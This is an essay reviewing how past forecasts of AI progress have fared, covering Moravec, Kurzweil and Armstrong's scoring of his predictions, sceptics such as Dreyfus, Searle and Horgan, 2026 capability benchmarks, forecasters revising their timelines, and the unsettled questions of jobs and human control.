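Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated the price of computing, but Moravec's forecast has held up better, partly because Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's power was 200 times higher. A graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. Kurzweil's forecast required 20,000 trillion by 2019. Moravec's success is smaller than it looks, though, because the strongest AI systems run on many such chips.

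Moravec's forecasts about robots did much worse. Shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners well before 2010, but they had no machine that could also dust the shelves and take out the rubbish. He had himself explained the difficulty in *Mind Children*, where he observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test, but very difficult to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

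The most interesting open prediction concerns the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass the test by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that people who talked with both OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person for five minutes judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Few people would now bet against Kurzweil, but he hasn't won yet, because the bet requires two-hour interviews.

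### How Kurzweil marked himself

Kurzweil has more at stake in his record than most forecasters. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses rely on the credibility of his vision. He co-founded Singularity University in California, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on technologies that advance exponentially.

In 2010 Ray Kurzweil marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings he could find. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia did the same. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements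 and 34 volunteers, who together made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

| Who marked the predictions | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

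Kurzweil's own assessment covers fewer statements, and his 14% includes some he thought partly right. The difference is still too large for generous rounding to explain. Part of it probably comes from different interpretations of words such as "common". One commenter on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil calls a product common once people can buy it, whereas most people call it common when they see it around.

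The independent percentages aren't precise either, because they depend on how Armstrong divided the text into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the failed prediction scored 50%. A single mistake could also count against Kurzweil several times. The volunteers who assessed the 2019 predictions all agreed that five statements were plainly false, and most of these were about convincing virtual reality. They rated his statement that the human underclass would still be an issue as the most accurate.

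Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair for the predictions about 2009. Kurzweil generally did better on software than on hardware or medicine. When many AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, he predicted that massively parallel ones would be in wide use by 2019. He was right about them, and they are the technology that matters most to the prophecy.

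### The sceptics' record

The sceptics are harder to score because they seldom gave dates. A prediction that machines will never do something can be refuted but never fully confirmed, and the reverse is true of a prediction that they will do it one day. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorted predictions by type before judging them, and applied the same tools to the critics Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle as to Kurzweil.

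In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in a 1965 paper, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", that experts see at once what matters in a situation, rather than following rules, because they have bodies, needs and long experience. He also remarked that no program could yet play even amateur chess, but two years later he lost a game to a computer.

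Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon and Newell's dates, since their chess prediction took 39 years to come true. He was also largely right about their method. Researchers made much faster progress once they stopped writing rules by hand and let programs learn from examples, which is closer to how he thought people acquire skill. But he also thought that many abilities depended on having a body and needs, and systems with neither now do a great deal of what he had in mind.

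Searle did not make a forecast. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he matches the symbols against the book and passes out answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than this man does. Because he assumed that the answers are perfect, a brilliant chatbot does not refute his argument, and nobody can use the argument to predict that chatbots will fail.

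Many left-wing writers have nevertheless slid from one to the other. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, from February 2026, collects examples. The novelist Cory Doctorow called AI a "word guessing program", and *The Nation* compared its knowledge to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. Transformer traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with the joke acronym "SALAMI" to show how ridiculous it is to ask whether AI understands. But calling surgeons "meat" would make it sound just as ridiculous to ask whether they understand anatomy, even though they do.

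Transformer objects that these writers mistake a description of how AI works for proof that it can't do much, and compares them with people who dismissed global warming because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the air. The comparison is apt, because predicting the next word of a proof may require working out the proof. One of the dismissals does make a testable claim. *The New York Review of Books* wrote that chatbots rearrange fragments of existing text but do not transcend them, which is hard to maintain now that AI has proved theorems nobody had proved before.

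In early 2020, an article in *Current Affairs* said that computers were superhuman at chess but "nowhere near proficient at writing *Current Affairs* articles". This was true at the time, as Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess had been, and it stayed true for about as long. By 2023 chatbots could write a passable magazine article in a minute. The article also reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, considered superintelligence a minimal concern. In 2023 Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

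When Bendle called posthumanist claims "often preposterous" in 2002, he was talking about science and technology in general, including immortality and uploading, which are no closer to working today. That description has aged badly only for claims about machine intelligence. He also complained that posthumanists presented unlikely claims as near certainties, and the results of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 support that complaint.

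The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in San Jose in 2008. He argued that rapid progress in computers did not guarantee progress elsewhere, since researchers had made little headway against cancer and schizophrenia and did not know how brains make minds. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) admits that ChatGPT surprised him and says the movement, which used to amuse him, now frightens him. But he still considers the singularity a pseudoscientific fantasy, partly because there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since the debate.

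That is too harsh on cancer research. Before 2011, most people with advanced melanoma died within a year, but in a trial of two newer drugs taken together, 43% of patients were alive after ten years. Horgan's general point still holds against Kurzweil, who expects everything to speed up, but it is weaker against someone who predicts only that machines will get cleverer. Horgan also described language models in 2025 as "automated-plagiarism algorithms", a description that was outdated within about a year.

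Over the whole period, the sceptics have judged dates well. Anyone who replied "not within twenty years" to each prediction of human-level AI made between 1958 and 2000 would have been right every time. The same reply has worked badly since about 2020, and its earlier success gave people no way to predict when it would start to fail.

### What machines can do at the end of 2026

AI's successes now extend beyond mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics and found that the best agents could accurately do the concrete calculations such research requires. Agents did almost as well without access to the web or background papers, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature.

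Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) compared an AI system with practising physicians on very hard published cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. The system reached the right diagnosis about 85% of the time and the physicians about 20%. The physicians were not allowed to look anything up, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital.

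AI models have improved at software tasks faster than a leading forecaster expected. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that it had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in less than three months. The newer estimate ranged from 5 hours to 66 because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

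These scores exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run a model for users.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to estimate the longest task an agent can complete four times out of five. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are more than thirty times as long. Naam thinks that benchmark tasks are too tidy, because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that they measure difficulty by the speed of a generally skilled programmer, when a specialist might be up to ten times faster.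 A thirtyfold gap is about five doublings, so it could close within two years if performance at real work doubled every four months, as METR's benchmark scores have, but Naam presents evidence that it has been improving much more slowly.

AI models are particularly weak at tasks that call for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch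 AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In theoretical physics, too, agents can do the calculations, but *TheoPhysEval* acknowledges that they have not yet led a breakthrough. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took published results, changed the conditions and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside help, the best model solved 32 of the 43 problems and the worst solved 8. Most did better with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out steps of the argument.

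### Changes of mind

AI's progress in mathematics has led some cautious people to shorten their forecasts. Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He accepts that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies want training methods that work and don't much mind whether anyone understands why.

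Patel's change of mind deserves some weight because he was not someone who would have made the prediction anyway. He had spent a year and a half arguing that models learn too poorly on the job to replace people, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still holds that this weakness limits their usefulness. His argument is less certain than his sincerity, because a mathematician can usually check a solution easily, whereas an AI company may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.

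Nathan Lambert, who also builds language models, drew a different conclusion from much the same progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering within a few years, but he thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models very different in kind.

Two weeks after his essay, Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of the scenario *AI 2027*. As Patel summarizes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. They differ mainly over whether better AI can keep speeding up research when the supply of chips stays fixed. Erdil's median date for full automation is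 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, still far short of the robots Moravec forecast.

The end of 2028 will not settle who was the better forecaster. If no explosion has happened by then, the result will favour Erdil by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (80% against 50%), which is weak evidence. The most alarming forecasts are even harder to judge. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If nothing of the kind happens, that will not prove him wrong, because he never called it likely.

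### Jobs and control

Nearly all these predictions concern the claim that machines will outperform people at thinking. The record supports much of this claim, though the advances came later than most enthusiasts expected and much sooner than most sceptics did.

There is less evidence about whether machines will make people redundant, and one famous prediction that they would was wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, and Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. Kurzweil similarly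 predicted that most meetings would be remote by 2019. The technology was ready, but people preferred to meet in person, and most meetings became remote only in 2020, because of the pandemic.

Forecasts of succession can barely be tested yet. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, so his prediction about control can't be checked until that intelligence exists. Moravec's and Sutton's forecasts span decades or centuries. People are still in charge in 2026, and a run of predictions about chess and chips has proved correct, but both facts are little evidence of whether succession will happen.

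No result could bear on whether succession would be good, because that claim is not a forecast.
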